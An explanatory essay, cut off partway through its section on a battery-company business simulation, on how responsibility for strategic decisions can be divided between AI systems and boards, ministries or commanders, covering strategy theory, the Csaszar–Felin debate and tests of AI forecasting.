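# Dividing responsibility for strategy between automated systems and human or institutional decision-makers

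## Strategy, decisions and the kinds of help a system can give

Dividing responsibility for strategy means deciding which parts of an organisation's most important choices an automated system may make or shape, and which parts stay with people and the institutions they answer to. Companies, ministries, armed forces and hospitals face this problem. For decades, software gave them figures and forecasts. Large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text, can also draft a strategy, including options, arguments and a recommended course of action. A company's board could treat such a draft as background reading, approve or reject it, or let the system act on some of it directly.

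Here, "decision-maker" means the person or body with the recognised authority to make a choice binding, such as a minister, board, commander or legislature. Much of the theory comes from business schools, and some of it applies only partly to government.

### What makes a choice strategic

A strategy is a small set of choices about aims and main commitments that guides many later choices and is hard to reverse. Tactics are the shorter-lived choices people make to pursue a strategy in a particular situation, and operations are the recurring choices that keep the work going. In *AI as strategist*, Joshua Gans (2026) gives the example of a global retailer considering whether to enter a new region. Whether to enter is a strategic question. How much stock to put in each store is an operational one, and a manager who gets it wrong can correct it with the next delivery. An opening-season discount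 to draw customers away from a local rival would be tactical.

*A Formal Theory of Strategy*, by the economist Eric Van den Steen (2013), defines a strategy as "the smallest set of (core) choices to optimally guide the other choices". In its model, each person in a group makes one choice that affects a common project, knowing a good deal about their own choice and little about anyone else's. Left alone, they all do what looks best locally, and the results do not fit together. One person, the strategist, can then investigate some of the choices at a cost and announce a few of them to everyone else. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by acting differently, the announced choices are exactly a strategy by this definition. The published version (2017) widens the definition to choices that guide "or force" others, which brings in moves that leave a competitor little room.

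The set can be very small. In one simple example with 1,000 choices that all interact equally, the strategist investigates and announces at most six or seven, even when investigation costs nothing. If everyone shares the same objective, one choice is enough. No real organisation is so symmetrical, so the exact numbers have limited application, but the example shows why a strategy can be much shorter than a plan.

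The set should mainly contain choices that interact strongly with many others, because settling one of them gives direction to the others. A choice is also more strategic when people are uncertain beforehand how it will be made. On Van den Steen's account, "Maximise shareholder value" is a poor strategic choice because everyone in the company already expected it, so nobody learns from it what their colleagues will do. A decision about what the company will *not* do can be highly strategic because employees may not have expected it and can learn from it how others will act.

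*What Makes a Decision Strategic?* (Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger, 2018) also treats interdependence as central. The paper describes interdependence among decisions that an organisation makes at the same time, between its decisions and those of other actors, and across time. The retailer's entry involves all three. It affects how many warehouses the company needs, may provoke a price cut from a local chain, and limits what the company can afford five years later.

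In Van den Steen's model, irreversibility always makes having a strategy more valuable, and it makes the decisions that interact with the irreversible one more strategic. It does not necessarily make the irreversible decision itself more strategic, and can make it less so. This differs from an influential line of management thought, which Van den Steen traces to Pankaj Ghemawat's 1991 work, that treats commitment and irreversibility as the mark of a strategic decision. Suppose the retailer is about to sign a twenty-year lease on a warehouse. Because it cannot undo the lease, it should first settle which region and what sort of customer it wants. An irreversible purchase that affects no other decision may be expensive, but it is not strategic. Strategies themselves tend to become hard to reverse, whatever they contain, because so many other choices depend on them.

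People do not always notice when a choice is strategic. *Special Issue Introduction* (Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger, 2018) summarises a scheme by Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony that classifies decisions by whether an organisation calls them strategic, whether they really are, and whether they come up once or repeatedly. "Hidden" decisions are one-off strategic choices that nobody labels as strategic. Repeated choices can also go unrecognised, and automation makes this mistake easy. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that tasks such as continual price adjustment often sit inside one department, yet become strategic once they determine a firm's competitive posture or how it allocates resources at scale. A company that automates its daily pricing as an operational convenience may therefore automate part of its strategy without its board ever discussing it.

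### The steps of strategy-making

Making a strategy involves several kinds of work, and a system may be useful for only some of them. The retailer's case, with some invented details, illustrates each kind in turn.

| Step | What it settles | The retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | What the choice is about, and what lies outside it | Is the trouble slow growth, or dependence on one country? |
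| Setting objectives | What the strategy should achieve, and how much each aim weighs when aims conflict | Faster growth against steady dividends |
| Generating options | Which courses deserve attention | Open stores, buy a local chain, sell online only, stay out |
| Forecasting results | What would probably follow from each option | Sales, costs, a rival's response |
| Comparing | How the options stand against the objectives | Buying a chain is quicker but ties up more cash |
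| Choosing | Which option the decision-maker prefers | The board favours the purchase |
| Committing | Who is now bound, and by what | Directors sign the contract and move the budget |
| Revising | When new evidence justifies a change | After two years, expand or withdraw |

The order is looser than a table suggests. A bad forecast may lead the board to reconsider its options, and a new option may change what the problem seems to be. Framing in particular never quite ends. Csaszar and colleagues give people a central part in framing at every level of strategic reasoning, from simple forecasting to inventing a new kind of business. People's task ranges from identifying the relevant outcomes for a forecast to coming up with the problem a new business would solve.

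Choosing an option is easily confused with committing to it. A consultant can reach a firm view about the best option but cannot sign the contract. As Gans reads Van den Steen's theory, a strategy from the firm's own leader generally works better than one from an outsider because other people will plan around an announced strategy only if they believe the firm will follow it, and the leader controls the decisions that ensure it does.

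In these steps, one person can hold the whole problem in mind and keep its parts consistent. A person with long experience also knows things that were never written down, such as how a supplier behaves under pressure, and can persuade colleagues. But one person usually lacks breadth. Leiblein and colleagues report Jackson Nickerson and Nicholas Argyres's argument that complex problems require more kinds of knowledge than one person has, so groups need to *formulate* them as well as solve them, and that a superficial formulation can undermine everything that follows. The sociologist James Evans, as summarised by Csaszar and colleagues, goes further and argues that strategy needs disagreement inside an organisation. He wants AI systems to bring out conflicting views rather than deliver a single recommendation.

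An institution also has powers that even a well-informed adviser lacks. It can bind its subordinates and successors, keep a record of its reasons, and answer to somebody, as a board does to shareholders and a cabinet does to a parliament. A military command, by contrast, usually gives the decision to one commander and the analysis to a staff. The argument about breadth of knowledge comes from research on firms, and it should apply fairly well to cabinets and commands because they face the same shortage. It does not cover legitimacy, however. A cabinet brings ministers together partly because each has a recognised claim to be heard, and they would still have that claim even if one official knew everything they know.

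### Which part of the work a system does

*The New Science of Management Decision* (Simon, 1960) distinguished programmed decisions, which are routine and follow a definite procedure, from non-programmed decisions, which are new, badly structured or unusually important and have no ready procedure. Restocking a shop is close to the programmed end, and entering a region is close to the other. Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, did not think the distinction marked a permanent limit for computers. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had announced that research on human problem-solving would soon enable computers to exercise judgement and intuition, the core of a manager's work. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg later dated his doubts about Simon's view of intuition to his 1977 review of the book, and scholars still dispute whether a machine can exercise judgement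 and intuition.

Simon's distinction applies to whole decisions, which makes it a blunt tool for describing a system that does one part of a decision and leaves the rest to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a finer one. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far, and they divided the work into four stages:

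1. Acquiring information. For the retailer, a system gathers sales records, rents and census data for the region.
2. Analysing information. It estimates demand and projects the costs of each way of entering.
3. Selecting a decision. It picks out a course of action, or helps a person to pick one.
4. Carrying the decision out. It places the orders or changes the prices.

A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A system might do all of the gathering, most of the analysis and none of the selecting. An older ten-level scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank covers the selection stage. Near the bottom, the computer presents a full set of alternatives. One level up it narrows them to a few, and at the next it suggests one. At the top it decides and acts without regard to the person.

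Two kinds of decision support fit on this scale, and the difference between them matters for strategy. In information-driven support, the system sets out options and evidence but does not name a best option. It works mainly at the first two stages, and listing options extends it only to the low end of the third. It supplies considerations, which are facts, forecasts, values or constraints that count for or against an option. In recommendation-driven support, the system selects an option and recommends it as the best, but a person must accept it before anything happens. If the system also acts on its choice, it has gone beyond support and entered the fourth stage.

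Some designs fall near the border between providing information and recommending an option. When options are listed in order of predicted profit, none is explicitly labelled as the best, but most readers will assume the top one is. A shortlist of three does not include a recommendation, but a person or a system has already rejected the other candidates.

The scale omits parts of strategic decision-making at both ends. It begins with gathering information, but a system can gather relevant information only if the problem and the criteria for success are already roughly known. That suits tasks such as air traffic control, where everybody knows that the aircraft must stay apart. In strategy, framing the problem and setting objectives can decide most of what follows, yet the scale has no separate stage for them. It also has no stage for commitment, such as binding a company to a purchase, which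 is a different act from carrying the purchase out.

Researchers also disagree about what such frameworks are good for. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a position paper by David Kaber, doubt that levels of automation have much predictive value or offer useful guidance for designing highly automated systems. Their objection is a reason not to infer how well people will work with a system from its position on the scale, but it applies less to using the stages just to state clearly what a system does. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves warned that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it. A director who receives a recommendation has to judge an answer instead of working one out, and may judge it badly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without checking it enough.

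### Ability, authority and accountability

An exact description of a system's task does not establish how well the system performs it, whether the system is allowed to make the final decision, or who is responsible for the result. Discussions of AI and strategy often move between these questions without distinguishing them. For example, after someone shows that a model writes good business plans, people start discussing whether it should run the company.

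Csaszar and colleagues separate a system's capability from the discretion it is given. The Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars put the car's capability and its independence from the driver on one scale, as if the two rose together. For strategy, Csaszar and colleagues use two scales, one for the reasoning a task demands and one, with four tiers from analyst to chief executive, for the discretion an organisation grants. A very capable system might still not merit discretion, because nobody can check its work in time. A system could also earn discretion in a narrow area through measured results, without reasoning in a way a human strategist would recognise. Both claims are conceptual, and Csaszar and colleagues leave open whether the two scales will converge in practice.

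Authority, in this sense, means holding a decision right, which is the right to settle a given question, as distinct from the ability to answer it well. If the retailer lets a pricing system set prices and the system sets them badly, customers still pay those prices. A system whose forecasts beat the board's every year has no decision right until someone grants it one. Gans asks managers whether the AI should have the final say on each type of decision or merely inform it.

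Gans's own analysis offers an unexpected reason to sometimes give a system the final say. A strategy creates value both by setting a good course and by getting everyone to follow the same one. Staff who trust the strategist's judgement follow without orders, so formal control is worth more when trust is low. A firm might therefore give a system control in areas where its analysis is strong and disagreement is wide. This result comes from a theoretical model of a hypothetical AI, far more capable than those available when Gans wrote, and the value it measures is value to the firm. A health ministry could not rely on it in the same way, because patients and legislators who distrust a system would have grounds to complain if the ministry responded by giving the system more power.

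That complaint is about accountability, the duty to explain a decision to others who can impose consequences. Csaszar and colleagues count it among the practical conditions for delegation, because an organisation has to be able to assign responsibility and audit what the system did. They also observe that organisations often demand explanations for reasons of governance, since the people who oversee a system would need an explanation even if the system performed perfectly well without giving one.

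Delegation therefore gives a system only the right to make decisions within stated limits, while someone remains answerable for the result. Boards have long delegated to managers in this way, giving them a budget and a remit. But a manager can lose a bonus or a job and software cannot, so the consequences have to fall on whoever granted the right, set the limits or failed to watch them. If the retailer enters the region on a system's advice and loses heavily, its shareholders will question the directors. The directors can say that they followed the system's recommendation, but they will also have to explain why they thought that was good enough.

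## The arguments over whether a machine can derive a strategy

Directors who defend a decision by citing a system's recommendation are assuming that a machine can work out a good strategy. Scholars of strategy disagree about whether it can. In August 2025 the journal *Strategy Science* and a laboratory at the University of Utah held a conference on the question. Seven panellists turned their remarks into short essays, which the journal published in 2026 as *Can AI Do Strategy? A Dialogue and Debate*. Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan answered yes, on one condition, and Teppo Felin of the University of Utah answered no. The essays deal mainly with firms, and their central disagreement is about what a machine could work out, regardless of who has the right to decide.

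### Older doubts about formal planning

Similar doubts arose long before language models. Mintzberg's *The Rise and Fall of Strategic Planning* (1994) attacked the corporate planning departments of earlier decades. Planning, in his sense, is a formal procedure that breaks strategy-making into steps, assigns each step to someone and adds up the results. He argued that no such procedure could produce a strategy, because breaking things into parts is analysis, while a strategy is a synthesis, a new view of how the parts fit together.

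Henry Mintzberg blamed the failures of formal strategic planning on three assumptions. Planners assumed that the world would stay predictable while they planned. They also assumed that strategists could work at a distance from daily business, using figures that arrive late and leave out what a salesman hears from a customer. Finally, they assumed that a formal system could do what an experienced mind does with scattered information. Mintzberg added that many real strategies begin without a plan, when a company tries several things, some of them work, and its managers notice a pattern.

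The argument against written procedures does not directly apply to language models, because nobody wrote down the steps they follow. The point about distance does apply, because a model works from what people have recorded and misses much of what Mintzberg's planners missed.

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), a paper on public policy, the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber contrasted "tame" problems, such as an equation or a chess puzzle, with "wicked" ones, such as urban poverty. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because the information a planner needs depends on the solution the planner has in mind. Someone who attributes poverty to a weak regional economy will collect different figures from someone who blames a lack of skills. There is also no final test of a solution, because its effects keep spreading. Planners cannot practise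 on a wicked problem, because each one is essentially unique and each attempt changes the situation.

A machine that needs a fixed question and a score would do badly on the problems Rittel and Webber describe. But they were writing about human planners, who do badly on them too. Their argument shows that strategy is hard for anyone, not that people have an ability machines lack.

### Csaszar's case: machines lack a score to learn from

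Csaszar defines strategy as choosing present actions that create superior future value. This takes foresight, the ability to predict which course will turn out better. He expects larger systems to do this, rather than a chatbot that a chief executive asks what to do. These systems would use language models as components, much as a circuit uses transistors, and combine them with search programs, a firm's private data, experiments and simulations.

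He argues that such systems could improve the three mechanisms behind strategic thinking. *Organizations as artificial intelligences* (Csaszar and Steinberger, 2022) had used the same three mechanisms to organise a review of more than 100 works of organisation theory that borrow from AI research.

Representation is the simplified picture of a problem that a strategist works with. The retailer's board might reduce a new region to rents, incomes and the number of rivals, because people cannot keep many more factors in mind. A machine can use a model with far more variables and links between them.

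Search means looking for alternative courses of action. A company's board may consider four, most of them close to what the company already does. Csaszar compares automated search for strategies to chess and Go programs, which score positions fairly roughly but search through enormous numbers of moves. Even with rough scoring, a fast enough program can find good moves that a person would never reach. In business, a system might generate and score millions of combinations of business model and market.

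Aggregation combines several judgements into one. One program could draft the retailer's plan, a second attack it, a third simulate the local rival and a fourth the customers, and then the cycle could repeat. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) tried the second role by giving the language model GPT-4 a one-paragraph plan for a business school that had received a billion dollars and wanted to concentrate on technology and entrepreneurship. GPT-4 produced 15 objections, including that a curriculum built around current trends could quickly go out of date. The researchers judged the objections they discussed to be reasonable, and they noted that a program, unlike a junior employee, feels no awkwardness about contradicting the chief executive.

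These mechanisms let a system produce and compare more strategies, but they don't show which ones are good. A chess program improves because every game has a result, but the retailer gets only one result, several years after entering the market, and never learns what would have happened if it had stayed out. Csaszar considers the lack of a performance signal the main obstacle, and he wants strategy scholars to remove it by building three kinds of measurement.

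The first kind is the performance benchmark, a standard prediction task using cases the system has not seen, such as how a share price will react to an announcement or whether a product launch will succeed. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes one such contest. The second kind is the comparative evaluation, in which experts rate machine-written and human-written plans for novelty, feasibility and expected value. Csaszar wants machines to beat the human plans, since matching them would prove little. The third kind, the capability assessment, would test a system for what a board would want to know about a future chief executive: knowledge of the field, attitude to risk, style of leadership, and skill at reasoning about causes and what would have happened otherwise.

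These measures only approximate strategic quality, so a system could get better at scoring well on them without getting better at strategy. A share price reaction reflects what investors expect that day. Experts may give high marks to a fluent plan that would fail. A system may reason well about causes in a test and still choose badly. Csaszar and colleagues themselves cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target.

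Strategic choices are rare, and their results appear slowly and are hard to separate from the effects of other events. So the more strategic a choice is, the harder it tends to be to score. A firm can get steady feedback on daily pricing, but not on entering a region. Scoring is harder still for a ministry, which has no single measure of results like profit.

### Felin's case: strategy needs theories of what nobody has tried

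Csaszar and colleagues sort strategic questions by the causal reasoning they demand. The easiest is what will happen if present trends continue. The next is what a familiar action would cause, followed by what an action the firm has never taken would cause. The hardest is what new arrangement would make a desired result possible. Most of the panel would let machines answer the first question. Felin's objection applies mainly to the last, which he regards as the core of strategy, and he gives three reasons.

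His first reason is that AI systems learn from records of the past, while strategy needs causal theories about the future. A causal theory explains what an intervention would change, which may not be clear from a record of what usually occurs together. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, illustrate this with powered flight. Around 1900 the evidence was against it. The scientist Joseph LeConte had argued that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly, the aviator Otto Lilienthal had died trying to fly in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed in public nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded. Anyone who based their beliefs on this evidence would have given up. The Wrights divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and used that division to decide which experiments to run.

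Felin and Holweg call this gap between belief and evidence "data-belief asymmetry", and they admit that they chose a case in which the stubborn people were right. Karim Lakhani, a panellist from Harvard Business School, replies that the Wrights were building on thirty years of aviation research. Felin and Holweg agree that the brothers studied Lilienthal's notebooks. The example shows that somebody has to decide which past data matter, but it is much weaker evidence that the Wrights' theory came from anywhere other than the past.

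Felin's second reason is that machine learning reduces error across a population of cases, while a strategist decides for one firm, whose advantage may lie in whatever makes it unusual. He cites research in which disagreement among the judges of start-ups predicted success, which suggests that averaging their opinions loses useful information.

Felin also cites Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) on how little a correlation may explain about a single case. But the book's main finding is awkward for his argument. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies and found that in nearly all of them simple formulas predicted individual outcomes at least as well as trained clinicians did. He did accept that people should sometimes overrule a formula, for example when it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight but he has just broken his leg. Such exceptions may well be common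 in strategy, but Felin would still need to show that strategists can tell real ones from imagined ones.

Felin's third reason is that a language model can combine ideas in countless ways, but most combinations are useless, and the model tends to produce those that resemble combinations in its training data. A strategist uses a theory to pick out the few worth trying, and may add an element that nobody had thought relevant. Csaszar answers that a machine could search on a huge scale with a rough evaluator. In chess, however, the rules define winning, and programmers can build or train an evaluator from there. For the retailer, somebody has to say what makes an untried combination promising, which is close to what Felin means by a theory. Both men think a machine needs a way to recognise a good idea that nobody has tried, but Csaszar believes it could learn this from measurement, while Felin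 believes it could not learn this from any record of the past.

A formal model gives Felin's side some support. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) models competition among AI systems that learn from feedback and plan only a limited distance ahead. The competitors can settle into self-reinforcing patterns in which innovation stops, and people then matter because they can introduce new causal ideas. A system built to plan further ahead, or to run experiments with no immediate return, might behave differently.

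### The language model of 1633

Felin and Holweg illustrate their case with a thought experiment about a language model trained on everything people had written by 1633, the year the Inquisition tried Galileo for holding that the Earth moves round the Sun. Nearly all those texts, from Aristotle and Ptolemy to the standard textbooks, put the Earth at the centre. They argue that a language model has no measure of truth except how often its training texts make a claim, so this one would call Galileo's view delusional and give more credit to the astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. Adding Copernicus's book would make little difference, because so many other texts contradict it. By the same reasoning, a model asked about an untried strategy would repeat the conventional wisdom.

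The premise about frequency is too simple. A model trained to predict text has to continue passages by Galileo as well as Ptolemy, so it learns minority arguments along with popular ones. Galileo's *Dialogue*, published in 1632, would have been in the data. The model might well give the orthodox verdict if simply asked for its opinion. That would not show whether it could also set out the best case for a moving Earth or propose an observation to settle the question, which a strategist would care more about.

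The comparison with people is also uneven because it sets a typical machine answer against Galileo, one of the most exceptional minds in history. Most learned people in 1633 would have failed the same test, and the Vatican Observatory's *Galileo Condemned by AI* jokes that the Inquisition tried him because its own AIs had recommended it. Galileo also had a telescope, through which he had seen the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus, while the imagined model has only existing texts. Some of his advantage was access to new evidence. Csaszar's proposed systems would have some access too, because they would design experiments, and the retailer can open two trial shops whether a director or a program suggested them.

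Csaszar's main reply is that people, too, learn only from past experience. This defeats the simplest version of the argument, because if learning from the past ruled out new ideas, it would rule them out for people as well. The reply does not show that machines can have new ideas. Felin can answer that people do something different with what they learn, and he and Holweg point to children, who hear fragments of speech and then produce sentences they have never heard. But then the argument depends on how a system uses its data, and only tests can settle that. Felin's essay presents the limit as one that machines have "by construction". The earlier paper makes a more qualified claim, with a note acknowledging that future AI might replicate the human reasoning it describes.

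Felin offers a test of sorts by asking whether a Ranke-4B model, or any other AI, can reason about the future. Researchers at the University of Zurich built the Ranke-4B models from old books and newspapers, with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946, so that nothing later should influence their answers. Felin answers that such a model can only summarise how its sources talked about the future, but his essay gives no prompts, scores or comparison with people of the period. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, presents the models as tools for historical research. They are also small, with about 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. If one fails to anticipate a discovery, its size may be as much the cause as its dependence on the past.

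*Introducing talkie* reports a rough test of a larger model, which has 13 billion parameters and learned only from text written before 1931. The test measured how badly the model predicted the wording of nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The errors grew for events after the cutoff, notably those of the 1950s. This result is only weak evidence about reasoning, because any reader who had never met the words for later inventions would also make more errors.

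Leakage is another problem. Willison explains on his weblog that later text can slip into the training data and that modern models helped to tune talkie's chat version, so an impressive answer from it could reflect knowledge from after its cutoff. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) treats the forecasting accuracy of date-limited models as a conservative lower bound on what is predictable, whereas Felin takes their failures to show a limit on all such systems. The demanding version of the test is still open. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could derive general relativity by itself.

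### What results in mathematics and science change

Felin and Holweg wrote in 2024 that language models could not solve new problems, and they named the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus as a test that would show whether an AI system had learned to. François Chollet designed this set of visual puzzles in 2019 so that memorised answers would not solve them. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation verified that the Anthropic model scored 97.5% on the first version. A newer version, ARC-AGI-3, is harder and requires the system to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. People can solve every environment, while the foundation reported a score of 62.7% for Astra on its standard set-up in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

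AI has improved just as fast at mathematics. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% by September 2026, though the later score was on a corrected version of the set. The following month, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026).

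If even some of the new results hold up, a machine that learns from past text can find things that nobody had written down, and the broad form of Felin's premise is false. His conclusion about strategy could still be true, because mathematical problems are among the tamest, in Rittel and Webber's sense. They are already formulated, and a checker can accept or reject a proof without waiting years to see what happens. Csaszar says strategy lacks these conditions. The results therefore fit his diagnosis well, but they don't show whether anyone can create the same conditions for strategy.

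A disputed case from biology is closer to strategy. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, that Anthropic credited its model with a part in the discovery. A Copenhagen group then told the *New York Times*, for *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The dispute is partly about who first saw that the system deserved attention. Felin and Holweg rank that skill, formulating a problem, above solving one.

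### Framing, checking and the fallible expert

Mari Sako of Oxford bases her essay on that skill, using the sociologist Andrew Abbott's division of professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. In a merger, strategists and bankers collect the target's financial facts (diagnosis), analyse them using finance theory (inference) and recommend a structure for the deal (treatment). Sako expects machines to take over much of the first two. Treatment is harder for them because it relies on know-how that experts have never managed to write down and must suit a particular situation. Passing a professional exam is poor evidence of such judgement because the exam supplies the problem.

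In strategy, somebody has to frame the problem before diagnosis can start. Sako therefore asks what problem Csaszar's representation, search and aggregation are meant to solve. She considers the reply that a wide enough search could find problems as well as solutions. She answers that people would still have to choose among them, and that their choices would depend on who they are.

Sako's account of treatment covers both reaching a decision and carrying it out. A machine may be unable to carry out a decision only because nobody has given it the decision right, however well it reasons. Her argument about ability concerns reaching a decision, and it relies on the economist Daron Acemoglu's distinction between easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks. In an easy-to-learn task, actions have a simple link to an observable outcome, while in a hard-to-learn task that link is unknown or depends heavily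 on context. Hard-to-learn tasks raise the same verifiability problem that Csaszar describes. Sako allows that technology may one day make them easy to learn.

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, finds language models useful for generating ideas, simulating scenarios and spotting gaps in a vague goal. Her first worry is that their output is hard to check, because they can be distracted by irrelevant details, fail to notice missing information, or define a concept correctly and then misapply it. Much of the research she cites dates from 2023 to 2025, so newer models may have fewer of these faults. A firm can train and check a model against past results for routine choices, such as marketing campaigns, but nobody knows what a correct example of a large and original decision would look like, and this underlying problem is more lasting.

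Her second argument does not depend on how good the models are. Strategists often discover what they want while working on the problem. The retailer's directors may begin by asking for growth, see what it would do to the dividend, and realise that they wanted growth only up to a point. A system can help them put this into words, but only they can confirm that it has understood them. This gives people a permanent part in the work, even if a machine generates and compares every option and the directors have not yet begun to disagree about aims. The argument should also apply to government, though the people who confirm the goal there usually answer to others for it.

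Lakhani thinks critics compare machines with an ideal strategist who does not exist. He accepts that language models lack true causal reasoning, but says executives rarely use much of it either and mostly rely on rules of thumb and incomplete information. He thinks a fair comparison would be with human experts, who make many mistakes. He cites a German study of dental diagnosis in which experienced dentists had a false-positive rate of about 31% and a false-negative rate of about 49%.

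Lakhani's comparison is the useful one for a board, because the alternative to a machine's strategy is one from its own managers or consultants. But it does not answer Felin, whose argument is about the rare strategist who sees what others miss. A machine could beat the average manager without ever doing that. The dental example is also an imperfect guide to strategy, because researchers counted the dentists' mistakes using a reference diagnosis for each X-ray, and strategy has no equivalent.

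Lakhani proposes filling the gap with tournaments in which people alone, people with AI and eventually AI alone tackle the same strategic challenges. He takes the idea from Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who had computer programs play the prisoner's dilemma against one another for points. Axelrod could write the points into the rules of his game, but the organisers of a strategy tournament would first have to decide what counts as winning, and in a real organisation that decision is part of the strategy.

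## What tests of machine-made strategy have found

Researchers have already run several contests of roughly the kind Lakhani proposes, but they picked the winners in different ways. Some asked investors to rate written plans, some measured how much money real ventures raised, and others used the score from a business game or a simulated war. The same model can win by one measure and lose by another. All of these tests used models released before mid-2026, so their results do not cover Claude Opus 5 or Astra, which produced the recent puzzle scores.

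### Plans that impress their judges

Early tests relied on expert opinion. In the 2024 paper where GPT-4 criticised a business school's plan, Csaszar and colleagues also worked with a start-up accelerator, a programme that helps young companies grow. They had experienced investors rate business plans from a language model and plans that entrepreneurs had submitted. They also used a start-up competition to compare a model's ratings of plans with investors' ratings.

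Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, found that investors preferred GPT-3.5's plans to entrepreneurs' plans by 0.14 standard deviations. This is a small margin. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an average machine-written plan would beat about 56% of the entrepreneurs' plans. The model's own ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the judges' ratings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. This was a respectable result for a model now several generations old. But the ratings measure only how much investors liked the plans on paper, not whether the companies would have succeeded.

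The investors may simply have liked the writing. A field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported in 2023, shows that good writing can accompany poor judgement. According to Allen and McDonald's summary, consultants who used GPT-4 on tasks within its range completed 12.2% more tasks, worked over 25% faster and improved the quality of their output by more than 40%. On a business case outside that range, which required them to combine messy information about one company, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation, but their write-ups received higher marks for quality.

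A panel that saw only the write-ups would therefore have preferred the group that was more often wrong. The researchers could detect the errors because their case had a correct answer, which a real strategy seldom has. Newer models write better than GPT-4 did, so ratings of written plans are probably a weaker test now than in 2023.

### Forecasts made before the results were in

A model and an investor may agree about a plan because both are right or because they share a prejudice. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) raise this problem about the 2024 study in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* and use a market result instead of judges. Real results bring back the problem of leakage, because the model's training data may already include them. To rule this out, the researchers asked about outcomes that had not happened yet.

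The researchers used 30 American technology projects from Kickstarter, a website where the public pays in advance for products still in development. All 30 had launched after the models' training data ended and were still collecting money when the models and the people made their forecasts, between 31 October and 2 November 2025. The researchers put the forecasts in a public archive before anyone knew the outcomes. This makes the tournament a good example of the performance benchmarks that Csaszar thinks strategy needs.

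GPT-5 wrote a summary of about 500 words for each project, leaving out its name and how much it had raised. Nineteen models then compared every pair of projects in both orders, for 870 comparisons per model. In each comparison, the model picked the project it expected to raise more. Online, 346 managers each made three comparisons of the same kind. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 summaries from best to worst, working on paper and on camera so that they could not consult a machine.

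The main score was a rank correlation, which measures how closely a predicted order matches the true one. Random guessing would score about 0 and put about 50% of pairs in the right order.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| The best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| The managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
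| The weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Most of the GPT-5 models also did well, scoring between 0.67 and 0.71, so Gemini's result was not a one-off. The Claude models scored near the bottom among the machines despite doing well on most general tests, so a company choosing a forecaster that October would have had little to guide it. The lead over the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the lead over the best investor is less certain. With only 30 projects, its p-value is 0.063, which narrowly misses the usual standard for ruling out chance.

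Part of the gap may come from the procedure. Each model built its ranking from 870 small choices and wrote an analysis before each one. Csaszar and colleagues used this method because ranking a long list in one go is more prone to error, but the investors had to rank that way. The managers' ranking has a different weakness. It rests on 1,038 judgements spread over 870 comparisons, or about 1.2 per comparison, so it reflects individual hunches more than the collective judgement of a crowd.

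Combining forecasts, whether from several forecasters or from people and models together, did not improve on the best single model. This casts some doubt on Csaszar's hope that machines will improve strategy by aggregating many judgements. However, the organisers learned which model was best only after the money came in, and someone who has to choose beforehand may be safer with an average. Work by Doshi and colleagues on 60 start-up business models, summarised by Allen and McDonald, suggests the same. The AI models' individual ratings were often inconsistent and biased, while the pooled rankings tended to resemble those of experts.

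The tournament tested only one step of strategy, forecasting, and did so under favorable conditions. Someone else had framed the question and supplied the options, and the outcome was known within weeks. The money a project raises is also a poor guide to whether the product will work or ever earn a profit. The retailer might reasonably use such a system to rank 30 possible sites by first-month sales, and could check the ranking soon afterwards. It would have much less reason to trust the system on whether to enter the region at all.

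### Eight simulated years at a battery company

A strategist also has to commit money, see what happens and then commit more. Allen and McDonald tested this with Back Bay Battery, a simulation used in many business schools. The player runs a fictional battery maker for eight simulated years. At the start, about 80% of revenue comes from an established type of battery and the rest from a new technology, the supercapacitor. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a small research budget between the two.

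Around the fourth year, foreign competition pushes down sales of the established battery almost whatever the player does. The supercapacitor needs several years of steady investment before it sells well, but its sales can then grow very fast. Players who ignore it end up with a weaker company, while those who commit to it too early run out of money. The simulation also dismisses managers who keep losing money or badly miss their sales forecasts.

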